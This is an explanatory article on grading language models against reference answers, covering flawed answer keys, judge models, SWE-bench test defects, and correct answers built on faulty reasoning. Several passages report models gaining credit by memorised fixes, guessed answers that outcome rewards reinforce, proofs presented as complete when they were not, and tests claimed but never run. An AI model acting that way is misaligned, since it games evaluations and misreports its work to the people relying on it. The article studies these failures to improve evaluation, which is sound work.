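# Reference-based evaluation of language models and the defects it misses

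## What does grading against a reference answer measure?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to write replies to prompts. Developers, researchers and governments measure what these models can do mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions or tasks. Each item usually comes with a stored correct answer, called the reference answer (also the gold answer or the key). Reference-based evaluation scores a model by whether its outputs match the reference answers, and accuracy is the share of items on which they match.

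A model can reach a correct answer through a guess, a shortcut or an invalid argument, and it may then fail the same problem when the problem is reworded. Some researchers therefore also compare a model's answers with one another. These comparisons find some of the faults that accuracy misses, but they also introduce errors.

### From question to score

A school arithmetic problem asks what six pens cost if a pack of three costs £2. The reference answer, or key, is 4. The model receives the question and writes a reply, which often begins with the steps leading to the answer, called written reasoning or chain of thought. Here the reply might say that six pens make two packs and that two packs at £2 each cost £4, then end with "Answer: 4".

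The grading program uses only the last part, the final answer, which it extracts with a rule. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) defines the final answer as the result the model explicitly commits to, for instance after "Answer:" or in a box, or else the last clear number or symbol. If there are several, the last one counts. The program then compares the extracted 4 with the stored 4 and records a score of 1. A mismatch would give 0, whether the model got the sum wrong or the extraction rule picked up the wrong number. Accuracy is the average score over all items.

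That average can stand for two different quantities. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates benchmark accuracy (performance on these particular questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). People often want to know the second, which is more uncertain because the benchmark is only a sample of that population. The difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy.

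### Ways of comparing an answer with the key

Grading against a reference answer is difficult mostly because one correct idea can be expressed in many ways. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) treat each question as having a set of correct answers, and the grader must decide whether the response belongs to that set. If the set has one member, a program can check whether the response matches it character by character. In mathematics the set may be infinite (1/2, 0.5, 2/4 and so on), but software can often use algebraic rules to decide whether two expressions are equal. An answer in ordinary prose can be paraphrased in too many ways to list.

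Multiple choice avoids this by printing the correct answer among several wrong ones and asking for a letter. Frederick J. Kelly introduced the format in 1916 as a quick alternative to marking essays. It also changes the task from producing an answer to telling a right one from wrong ones. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the correct option without showing it the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, a set of four-option questions on 57 subjects where chance gives 25%, and 41% on the ten-option MMLU-Pro, where chance gives 10%. The options evidently contain usable cues, but the researchers point out that this doesn't show whether a given model relies on them when it can also read the question.

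For computer code, the comparison is usually made by running software tests. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes the benchmark of that name, in which the model receives a code repository and a description of a reported fault, and edits the code to fix it. The grader then runs tests that the model never sees. Some of them fail on the original code and should pass once the fault is fixed. Others already passed and should still pass, to check that the fix broke nothing else. The model gets credit only if its code passes every test.

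A more recent approach gives a second language model the question, the key and the free-form response, and has it judge whether the response matches the key. On hard problems from the MATH benchmark, Chandak and colleagues measured how well several graders agreed with a rule-based check, using Scott's π, on which 1 is perfect agreement. A judge with only 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) reached 0.97 when it had the key. A judge with 671 billion parameters and no key reached 0.72, and multiple-choice scoring reached 0.26. On science and general-knowledge questions, recent judges with the key agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with one another. For that test, though, the researchers had to discard more than half of the questions, many of which had no single definite answer without the multiple-choice options.

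All these methods are cheap to run because nobody has to read the replies one by one, and an evaluator can apply the same items and marking rule to every new model. Scale and consistency are the main advantages of automatic grading according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union. The guidance also warns that deciding to automate pushes evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score. Accuracy is still informative, particularly when it is low. If the answer key is sound and the extraction worked, a wrong answer establishes that something went wrong, though a right answer is weaker evidence that nothing went wrong.

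### How much of a score is luck?

Under ordinary scoring, as *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) points out, a lucky guess and real understanding earn the same point. On multiple-choice tests one can at least estimate the luck. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of four-option questions and picks at random on the rest. Its accuracy A is then

A = k + 0.25 × (1 − k), which gives k = (A − 0.25) / 0.75.

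At 70% accuracy, k is 0.45 / 0.75, or 60%. Out of 100 questions, the model knew 60 and guessed at the other 40, getting 10 of those right by luck. *MuseBench* (2026), a benchmark on the audiovisual arts, applies the same correction to each question separately because its questions have different numbers of options.

Negative marking, an older method used by examiners, gives one point for a right answer, nothing for an abstention and −1/(n − 1) for a wrong answer among n options, so a blind guess scores zero on average. With four options, the model with 70 right and 30 wrong answers would get 70 − 30/3 = 60, the same figure, though a model given the rule in advance may abstain and get a different score.

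The correction depends heavily on the assumption that guesses are blind. If the model can rule out two options on every question it can't answer, it guesses right half the time, and 70% accuracy means that it can answer only 40% without guessing. A model with a widespread misconception might do worse than chance on the questions it can't answer, and the formula would then understate how many it can. The calculation also doesn't identify which ten answers were lucky. Repeating each question helps with this. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) puts the probability of ten correct blind guesses in a row on a five-option question at about 0.0000001. But this assumes that the guesses are independent, and a model that always picks option C when it guesses will repeat a lucky answer as consistently as a known one.

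### What a single score leaves out

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LGMT*, use the term "coincidental correctness" for a right answer reached by luck, a shortcut or invalid reasoning. In the pen problem, a model might add the number of packs to the price of a pack when it should multiply them. For six pens it computes 2 + 2 and answers 4, which matches the key. For nine pens it would compute 3 + 2 and answer 5, when the correct price is £6. The model has a hidden defect, a fault in its reasoning or reliability that a correct answer on the tested item does not reveal. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, point out that on GSM8K, MATH and AIME, three widely used mathematics benchmarks, checking the final number is efficient but cannot establish that the steps leading to it were sound. The next section examines how often they are unsound.

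A single score also doesn't show whether the model would give the same answer if the question were worded differently. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a model correctly answered "Unknown" to a logic problem. They then reworded only one premise, a rule about the features of social media applications, keeping it logically equivalent. The model now answered "No", an error that a benchmark containing only the original version would have missed.

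This case is a failure of consistency, the agreement that logic or the task requires among a model's answers to related questions. The simplest kind is invariance, in which the answer stays the same when the question changes in a way that should not matter. Consistency can also require answers to differ, as with six pens and nine. *Check The Scoreboard* uses another kind, in which the option a model picks as correct must not be among those it eliminates when asked to rule out the wrong ones. An evaluator can check such rules, called metamorphic relations in software testing, without an answer key.

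A language model may answer the same question differently on a second run, because it usually chooses each word partly at random. Evaluators can reduce this randomness with a setting called temperature. According to guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, outputs still vary at temperature zero, for example because of how the provider groups requests for processing. The guidance recommends several trials per item and regards mean accuracy as insufficient on its own. A model with 83% accuracy might reliably answer 83 questions in 100 and reliably fail the others, or it might get every question right about five times in six. NIST found a smaller difference of this kind between two tasks from one benchmark, word problems about tables of penguins and judgements about whether arguments are valid. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on both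 tasks, but their results on individual questions were more consistent on the penguin task.

The largest omission is inputs that have no reference answer. Somebody must write and check each reference answer, which Zhou and colleagues consider too expensive for large-scale testing. People also ask language models questions whose answers nobody has settled beforehand. Benchmark accuracy can tell us about those questions only if we extrapolate from questions that somebody could settle.

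### When the key or the comparison fails

So far this section has assumed that the key is correct and the comparison accurate. Neither is guaranteed, and a judge model can fail even at the seemingly simple task of checking a response against a supplied answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen judge models on four question-answering datasets by replacing the correct keys with wrong ones. If the correct answer was the footballer Gianluigi Buffon, for instance, the new key might be another person or, in a harsher version, Paris. Each judge had to mark two responses against whichever key it had received, one that agreed with the original key and one that agreed with the replacement.

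With the original keys, OpenAI's GPT-4o graded 96.5% of responses correctly on one of the datasets, NQ-Open. When another answer of the same type replaced the key, the figure fell to 59.3%. Half of the responses matched their key and half did not, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 50%. The later GPT-5 fell only from 98.4% to 95.7%, although it lost about 12 points when the replacement was of a different type, as with Paris. The judges made their worst errors when the response matched the key but both contradicted what the judge had learned in training. They often rejected such responses. When the researchers used a judge's own mistaken answer as the replacement key, the drop in accuracy almost disappeared, which is good evidence that the judges were relying on what they had learned in training instead of the key. A firmer instruction to follow the key reduced GPT-4o's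 drop on NQ-Open from 37.3 to 22.5 points, while asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 40.3.

These keys were false by design. On an ordinary benchmark, the key and the judge's own answers will mostly agree, which probably explains why Chandak and colleagues found near-human agreement. The risk is greatest where the key is right and the judge is wrong, since the judge may then fail correct answers and pass answers that share its mistake. Out-of-date knowledge seems a less likely cause of such errors than one might expect, since Lee and colleagues found smaller losses on questions about fast-changing facts, perhaps because the judges were less confident about them.

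Software tests can encode the wrong requirement. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems, each reviewed by three experts before the benchmark's release in 2024. OpenAI, its publisher, withdrew support for it in February 2026 in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six software engineers reviewing each. It found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix did not need. One test file imported a function named `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the problem description, so a working solution that used another name failed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description did not specify.

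The percentages apply to the audited problems, which OpenAI picked because a strong model struggled with them. The defective problems number about 82, or 16% of the whole benchmark, and the unaudited problems may include more. Epoch AI, which had earlier estimated an error rate of 5 to 10%, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

The same investigation found that models also got credit without solving the problem. GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve as described. For one of these tasks, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the software's published history. All the leading models OpenAI examined could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem text, for at least some tasks.

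OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, then retracted the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes another full audit, in which 15 to 24% of the tasks were judged unsolvable. Some of the faults that OpenAI found can raise a model's score, because the tests cover too little of the requested feature and an incomplete fix can pass.

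METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) shows how much passing tests can overstate the quality of a fix. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written fixes without telling them who or what had written each one. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests. This figure is adjusted for their strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes that the projects had adopted. Some rejections concerned style, which the tests were not designed to check, and the models could not revise their work after criticism, as a human contributor would. In other cases the maintainers found that the code broke something else or did not fix the reported fault.

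## How often does a correct answer rest on faulty reasoning?

Measuring coincidental correctness requires reading the written reasoning behind answers that a grading program has marked right. Researchers who did this in 2025 and 2026 got very different results. They found almost no unsound solutions on textbook problems, but on hard science problems they estimated that between 8% and 44% of a model's correct answers came from a shortcut. Much of that variation comes from the difficulty of the problems and the strength of the model, but some comes from disagreement about what counts as a fault.

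### Ways to be right without a sound argument

A blind guess rarely succeeds on a problem that isn't multiple choice. More often, a model recalls a likely answer and checks it against only part of the problem. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai et al., 2026) describes a chemistry problem that asks for a thallium salt containing 81% metal by mass. The model recalled thallium sulphate, checked that it fit, and stopped. The answer was right, because thallium carbonate is 87% metal and thallium nitrate 77%, but the model never computed those figures and so had no grounds for excluding either salt.

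Incomplete enumeration has the same weakness. The model tries candidates one by one and stops at the first that fits, without showing that no other does. A model can also check a few small cases and assume that the pattern continues. One problem was to find the longest closed tour through 1,038 evenly spaced points on a circle. The model asserted a formula, checked it for four, six and eight points, and then substituted 1,038 without giving any argument that the formula holds in general.

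Sometimes errors cancel out. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of simplifying 16/64 by striking out the two sixes, an invalid method that yields the correct answer, 1/4. A model might also find x = −5 where the true value is 5, and still answer correctly because the question asks only for |x|.

A model can also jump to the correct answer without deriving it, which Mang and colleagues call a Miracle Step. In an olympiad problem about pairs of functions, a model tried two simple pairs, found that both failed, and then wrote down the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1. It checked this pair only for n = 1 and declared it the unique solution.

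These faults vary in seriousness. Mang and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters by rewarding correct final answers, then sorted the faults in the reasoning behind its correct answers into six types. The most common, with 34 cases, was applying an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x before showing that x is not zero. An examiner might deduct a mark for that and still accept the rest of the argument. The researchers also counted 22 numerical coincidences like the 16/64 example and 21 Miracle Steps. Any reported rate of faulty reasoning depends on which of these faults are included.

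Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, had Anthropic's Claude assess 2,000 solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model. Claude judged the reasoning flawed in 26.28% of the correct ones. Ye and colleagues also show how such answers add to a score, with a formula of the same form as the one for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests. The probability of valid reasoning, α, replaces the share of known answers, and the small probability that invalid reasoning succeeds, ε, replaces the 0.25. Accuracy A is then

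A = α + ε(1 − α),

and the share of correct answers that rest on invalid reasoning is ε(1 − α)/A. Take ε = 0.1. If the model reasons validly on 90% of easy problems, its accuracy is 91% and about 1% of its correct answers are flukes. If it reasons validly on only 20% of hard problems, its accuracy is 28% and 29% of its correct answers are flukes. The share rises steeply with difficulty even though invalid reasoning is no more likely to succeed.

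### Shortcuts on hard science problems

Ren and colleagues looked for this rise in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They use the term "solution hacking" for reaching the correct answer by replacing an essential step with a shortcut that does not establish the answer. A shortcut must meet three criteria to count. It must replace a step that the problem is meant to test, so guessing an incidental value does not qualify. It must bypass the skill being tested, not merely differ from the reference solution. The reasoning must also fail to establish the answer on its own, showing only that a candidate is compatible with some of the conditions.

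The same technique can therefore be a hack in one problem and legitimate in another. Trying candidate roots is fine where trial is an accepted method and the search covers every possibility. A hack also doesn't have to contain a wrong step. The researchers' checker that looked only for errors in individual steps passed 14.7% of hacked solutions and flagged 53.0% of clean ones, often for small slips.

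Eleven models produced 3,528 solutions to competition problems and to questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very hard questions written by experts. The prompt asked for full step-by-step reasoning and did not mention shortcuts. To learn what specialists would count as a hack, the researchers had 21 PhD-level annotators label 300 solutions from three of the models, with one annotator per solution. They used these labels to tune a panel of three judge models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), which flagged a solution if at least two judged it hacked. The judges saw the problem and the solution, but not the reference answer or the grade. No model judged its own solutions, so flagging one of those required both other judges to agree.

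The panel flagged 28.3% of the solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of those to HLE questions. On a separate set of 603 solutions to easy textbook problems, it flagged only 2.2%. These are percentages of all solutions, including wrong ones, although the definition requires a correct answer. The figures also include some weak or older models. With only the strongest current version of each model family, the competition figure falls to 16.1% and the HLE figure to 26.3%.

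Difficulty only partly explains the rate. PHYBench, a physics benchmark, is among the hardest sets in the study, yet its rate was 16%, against 42% for the mathematics questions in HLE. Ren and colleagues suggest that the form of the answer also matters, because an integer or the name of a compound is easier to guess and check than a symbolic formula.

### Derivation-adjusted accuracy

For anyone reading a benchmark score, the more useful figure is the share of correct answers that the panel flagged, h. Ren and colleagues use it to define derivation-adjusted accuracy, which gives credit only for solutions that are both correct and free of hacking:

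derivation-adjusted accuracy = A × (1 − h).

GPT-5.5's ordinary accuracy (A) is 48.1%, but 21.0% of its correct answers rest on faulty reasoning (h), so only 38.0% of all its answers are correct and soundly reasoned. The table gives Ren and colleagues' results for eight of the eleven models, in order of ordinary accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Share of correct answers flagged | Derivation-adjusted accuracy |
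|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 23.9% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 17.8% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

The adjustment moves Kimi-K3 from second place to first, Gemini from fifth to second, and GPT-5.5 from first to third. Gemini's rise is the least secure of these changes. Two of three judges had to object to a solution by GPT-5.5 or Kimi-K3, but Gemini sat on the panel, so its own solutions had only two judges, and both had to object. GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K3 faced the same rule, but with only about 320 solutions per model, each score has a margin of error of roughly five points, so the new order is suggestive at best. The 44.1% for GPT-4.1 is also uncertain because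 it rests on only about 30 correct answers.

Weaker models used shortcuts more often, but with less success. The panel flagged 60.4% of GPT-4.1's solutions, and only 7% of those had the right answer. It flagged 20.9% of Claude Opus 4.7's solutions, and about 43% of those had the right answer, as calculated from the published rates. A stronger model may use shortcuts less often and still gain more points from them.

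### How far to trust the count

The panel agreed with the experts on 75.4% of the labelled solutions. The experts considered 35.2% of those solutions hacked, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed with them 64.8% of the time. In chemistry, the panel's agreement was 64.9%, slightly below the 67% that such a judge would have reached. The panel did much better in mathematics, with 79.6% agreement compared with 54% for that judge.

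The panel caught 61% of the hacks that experts had confirmed and wrongly flagged 17% of the solutions they considered clean. Because the misses outnumbered the false alarms, 40 to 32, Ren and colleagues treat all their rates as lower bounds. But they had deliberately included many suspicious solutions in the sample, and where hacks are rarer, there are fewer to miss and more clean solutions to flag by mistake. With these error rates, the panel would overcount hacks whenever fewer than about 30% of solutions were really hacked, which could easily be true of the correct answers from the stronger models.

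The error rates clearly vary, however, because if they were constant the panel would have flagged far more than 2.2% of the easy solutions. The researchers also corrected an earlier single judge's results for the way they had drawn the sample, which raised the estimated rate for the three models in the sample from 31% to about 37% in mathematics and from about 21% to 38% in chemistry. An undercount is therefore plausible for solutions as a whole, but less certain for the correct ones alone. The expert labels are also uncertain, because nobody measured how often two experts would have agreed. About 3% of the sampled problems were defective, with wrong reference answers or impossible conditions.

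The definition of a hack is also open to doubt. In the paper's main example, the problem gives a 32-digit number N and asks for six consecutive primes whose product is N. The model took the sixth root of N, about 200,162, tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 for primality, and multiplied runs of six primes until one product equalled N. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because, in their view, the model used a local search instead of the number-theoretic derivation the problem was meant to test, and verified only that its candidate matched the given product.

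But finding six primes that multiply to N is enough to prove the answer, because every whole number has only one factorisation into primes. The search therefore doesn't seem to be a hack under the third criterion. Someone who only wants the primes can use the answer, but someone who reads the score as a measure of skill in number theory may be misled, because the method works only where there are few candidates and each is quick to check.

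The thallium solution is different because it has a hidden defect, a gap in its argument that exists whatever the examiner had in mind. Another salt could have had the same metal content, and the model did not rule this out. The six primes are correct and proved if the model ran the tests it described, but some models report tests they did not run. In one solution, a model reported an exhaustive check that a number was prime, and the judge accepted it. The expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1867.

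Solutions like the one with the six primes are probably a minority of those flagged. Numerical search and enumeration together account for about 16% of the hacks in mathematics and less than 6% in each of the other two subjects. In all three subjects, the panel attributed more than two-thirds of the hacks to a guessed formula or a guessed answer. These shares are rough, because the earlier single judge and the experts chose the same category for only about half of the solutions they agreed were hacks.

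### Forbidding the shortcuts

If a model could have derived the answers it reached by shortcut, forbidding shortcuts should make it derive them. Ren and colleagues tested this on the three panel models with four versions of an instruction to give a proper derivation or state that the problem could not be solved rigorously. The strictest version required the model to name its method in advance and mark each key step as derived or guessed. The share of hacked solutions fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and abstentions rose from zero to 22.5%. Derivation-adjusted accuracy also fell, from 34.7% to 31.3%, which suggests that the models could not produce a sound derivation for most of these problems.

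The drop also shows that the strict instruction suppressed some good solutions. In physics, where few hacks had earned credit, derivation-adjusted accuracy fell from 26.7% to 20.9%. A milder version, which permitted exhaustive enumeration where a problem calls for it, cut hacking to 12.6% and left derivation-adjusted accuracy almost unchanged at 35.1%. On competition mathematics, an instruction to prove that the answer was the only possible one raised derivation-adjusted accuracy from 51.9% to 56.2%, so some shortcuts had replaced derivations that the models could produce. Abstentions rose by 22.5 points while accuracy fell by only 8.2, so on balance most of the added abstentions replaced wrong answers, a benefit that accuracy does not measure.

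Newer versions of a model mostly hack less. The share of all solutions flagged fell from 49.5% to 37.0% across three versions of GPT, from 5.1 to 5.4, and from 20.7% to 13.4% across three versions of Gemini Pro, from 2.5 to 3.1. For Claude Opus, it fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in 4.8. Each family had its own outside judge, so the rates can be compared within a family but not between families.

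Ren and colleagues suspect that training is the cause. Reinforcement learning on problems with known answers typically rewards a matching final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a derivation. They did not test this, but Mang and colleagues ran a relevant experiment. They trained one copy of a small model with a reward for the final answer, and another with a reward for how well the whole solution met criteria written for that problem. The first copy produced 175 Miracle Steps and the second produced 50. The second made more errors that did not affect the answer (118, up from 67), probably because its solutions were longer and more detailed.

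The same experiment shows how repeated attempts inflate a score. On the 2024 AIME, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, the copy trained on final answers got about 58% of the problems right at least once in 1,024 attempts. A judge model accepted the reasoning behind a correct answer on only 26.7% of the problems.

### Where a Miracle Step gets its answer

Mang and colleagues also made the model state a final answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely candidates. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. On AIME, 64 different answers picked at random would include the right one about 6% of the time. The candidates included the correct answer for 83% of problems on which the model had produced a Miracle Step, compared with 63% of problems where it had made other kinds of fault. This fits the idea that the model had memorised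 some answers in training and jumped to them when its derivation failed. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is only a correlation, and it does not settle whether the written reasoning produced any particular answer.

To see whether leading models had the same problem, Mang and colleagues put together 32 questions. Faulty reasoning lay behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers (13.8%), 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 12 of 25 for o4-mini (48%). The researchers had chosen questions that their small model answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but always with faulty reasoning. These questions are therefore unusually easy to answer correctly with faulty reasoning, and the percentages are not general rates. The samples are also small, and 4 out of 29 is compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 30%. The test does show that the fault was not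 confined to one small model.

### When experts grade the whole proof

A proof problem has no final answer that can earn full marks by itself, so graders must read the argument. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), with four attempts at each. Four experts with olympiad experience graded the solutions out of seven points, with two experts per solution. The best model, an updated DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. Seven of the eleven scored below 5%. The models often treated a pattern in small cases as proof and dismissed crucial steps as trivial, but they almost always presented the problem as solved. Petrov and colleagues report that a separate 2025 study by Mahdavi and colleagues also found that models struggled with proof problems shortlisted for the International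 Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

A wrong final answer can also hide sound reasoning. On one USAMO problem, the model QwQ correctly found that every even number satisfied the condition, then put only 2 in its answer box. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to training in which every problem requires a single boxed answer.

A fair measure of coincidental correctness has to grade the same solutions on both their final answers and their reasoning. Comparing these scores with the same models' results on final-answer contests doesn't do this, because the problems are different and call for different skills. For example, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, note that OpenAI reported 99.5% for o4-mini on the 2025 AIME, whereas the model scored 6% on one of their tasks, which requires formal proofs that a program can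 check. A model can fail to write a formal proof without having guessed its AIME answers. IneqMath, a 2025 benchmark of inequality problems, is closer to a fair comparison. Ren and colleagues report that the top models' accuracy there dropped substantially once every step had to be sound.

The 2025 olympiad scores are now badly out of date. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Benchmarks* that GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 USAMO and GPT-5.4 scored 95.2%. A jury of three models graded the proofs and the team then reviewed every solution by hand, although on the two geometry problems the reviewers relied on the jury to find the errors. Other models scored far lower, and their final-answer scores predicted their proof scores poorly. Gemini 3.1 Pro outscored GPT-5.4 on a group of final-answer contests, 85.8% to 82.3%, but earned only 74.4% on the USAMO proofs. Claude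 Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% on final answers and 47.0% on proofs.

Results from the 2026 IMO were similar. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system based on Nvidia's Nemotron models. Official graders gave it 30 points out of 42, one more than a gold medal required. Four proofs received full marks, and the other two, which model graders had credited, received one point each. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) used a harsher standard, giving a proof seven points if it was complete and none if it left an essential step unproved. Another model audited each proof, and three former IMO medallists reviewed the audits. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems, while weaker models failed on the third problem in all 18 runs.

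Research mathematics is a harder test, because there may be no published argument to imitate. For *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues collected ten problems that mathematicians had solved but whose solutions were not yet published. In June 2026, about 30 specialists refereed 39 solutions from four AI systems without knowing which system had written each one. Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that needed no more than minor revisions. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, the best system solved six or seven problems and ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five, with some cases on the borderline. The referees often found that a solution covered the routine parts in meticulous detail but skimmed over the hardest step, calling it a standard argument or citing a paper that did not contain the claimed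 result. Such a solution can reach a true conclusion without proving the hardest step.

In the third batch, from October 2026, a system called ProofCouncil solved nine of ten new problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Three other systems solved four, three and none. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against combining the two batches into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring had changed. Scores in the third batch ranged from −1 to 1, and a system received zero for declining a problem, so a bad proof could score lower than no proof. The system that solved three problems declined five.

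Coincidentally correct answers are easier to spot when a model labels its guesses. The models Petrov and colleagues tested in 2025 hardly ever did. In August 2026, Dekoninck and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra gave 13 wrong answers on a set of research-level questions with a single final answer, and presented all 13 as guesses. If it labels its lucky correct answers just as reliably, readers could discount those too.

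## Can a grader find the fault by reading the reasoning?

Evaluators can grade a language model's written reasoning as well as its final answer. A good grader would then catch many of the lucky answers that count as correct when only accuracy is scored. But graders often miss a bad step when the final answer is right. Even when the written reasoning is sound, it may not be how the model reached its answer.

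### How step grading works

The model writes its solution in numbered steps. A grader checks each step against the problem and the steps before it, then reports the first false one. This is simpler than deciding which mistake did the most damage. The grader may be a human expert, a general language model, or a process reward model (a model trained to score individual steps).

Graders still need rules about what counts as an error. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions to 79 physics questions from HLE. They count a false claim as an error even if the model later corrects it. They don't count an approach that the model tries and abandons, or a plausible claim that lacks a proof. By these rules, 24 of the 154 solutions with correct answers contained a false step, but the argument for the answer itself failed in only two. One of those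 two was for a question about how a mute on a violin's bridge changes a resonance frequency. The model argued that the amplitude falls and answered "down". The frequency does fall, but it falls because the mute adds mass.

Physicists and language models often disagree about where an argument goes wrong. Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions. Separately, two language models debated all 237 and labelled them. The two sets of labels agreed 79.3% of the time on whether a solution contained an error. When both sets marked a false step, it was the same step only 51.4% of the time. The labels that researchers use to score a step grader are therefore uncertain too.

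### Right answers mislead graders

In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) took sound solutions to mathematics problems and damaged the reasoning while keeping the answer. They shuffled the steps, deleted an essential one, removed a premise from the question, or replaced the argument with a circular one. Nine models then graded the solutions from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as noticing the flaw.

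Each of the nine models could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems, but OpenAI's o1 detected the flaw in only 25.2% of the damaged solutions and GPT-5 in 51.6%. The best grader, Claude Fable 5, detected it in 83.4%. When the answer was wrong as well as the reasoning, every model detected a fault at least 97.4% of the time. In one problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave full marks to a circular solution in which a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" supposedly dictates that he has 20 trucks, and credited it with an equation it did not contain.

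To test whether the final answer caused these mistakes, Sun and colleagues added one to the final answers of damaged solutions that four smaller models had wrongly accepted. The models changed their verdict in 50% to 87% of cases, although the reasoning was no worse than before. Some of these changes are expected, because a wrong answer is another reason to reject a solution. But in their explanations, the models also more often criticised bad steps they had previously overlooked or excused.

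People had less trouble, though on easier problems. The 195 volunteers solved 80.8% of them and noticed the flaw in 74.5% of the damaged solutions. They did little better than chance when a step was missing, which was also hard for every model. Whether a missing step is a fault depends on the marking rules, and Yeadon and colleagues would often have accepted one. Some of the models' failures may therefore be due to leniency, although their instructions explained, with examples, that missing steps should lose marks.

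Real students make the same kind of lucky mistake. To work out (−8) − (−5), a student might take 5 from 8 and add a minus sign because the numbers are negative. This gives −3, which is correct, but the same rule gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the answer is 3. Imran and Bulathwela (2026), in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, studied 20,964 student responses to 15 questions on Eedi, an online mathematics platform. About 1.6% of the responses combined a correct answer with a misconception, and two questions accounted for 71% of these cases.

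On 61 such responses, Google's Gemini 3 Flash detected the misconception 84% of the time, and a small model trained for the task detected it 57% of the time. A second test, unlike the first, shows how much a right answer misleads Gemini. Among mathematics solutions written by a model and known to contain errors, Gemini detected 93.5% of those with a wrong final answer and 83% of those with a right one.

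False alarms are the larger practical problem. Imran and Bulathwela estimate that Gemini would raise about 4.3 false alarms for every misconception it found. Their follow-up, *The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), tested Gemma 4 26B, which can run on consumer hardware. The model also detected 84% of the misconceptions, but it wrongly flagged 18% of the students whose reasoning was sound. In 1,000 responses, roughly 600 are correct and soundly reasoned and 16 hide a misconception. The model would therefore flag about 108 students wrongly and 13 correctly, or eight false alarms per detection. Without a mark scheme describing the expected method, it wrongly flagged 25.4% of the sound responses. The mark scheme did not help it find more misconceptions.

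### Does it help to show the grader the key?

Yeadon and colleagues had eight models grade their physics solutions, first without the reference answer and then with it. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty solutions that a grader flags and the share of sound ones that it passes. The reference answer raised balanced accuracy from 63.7% to 79.6%.

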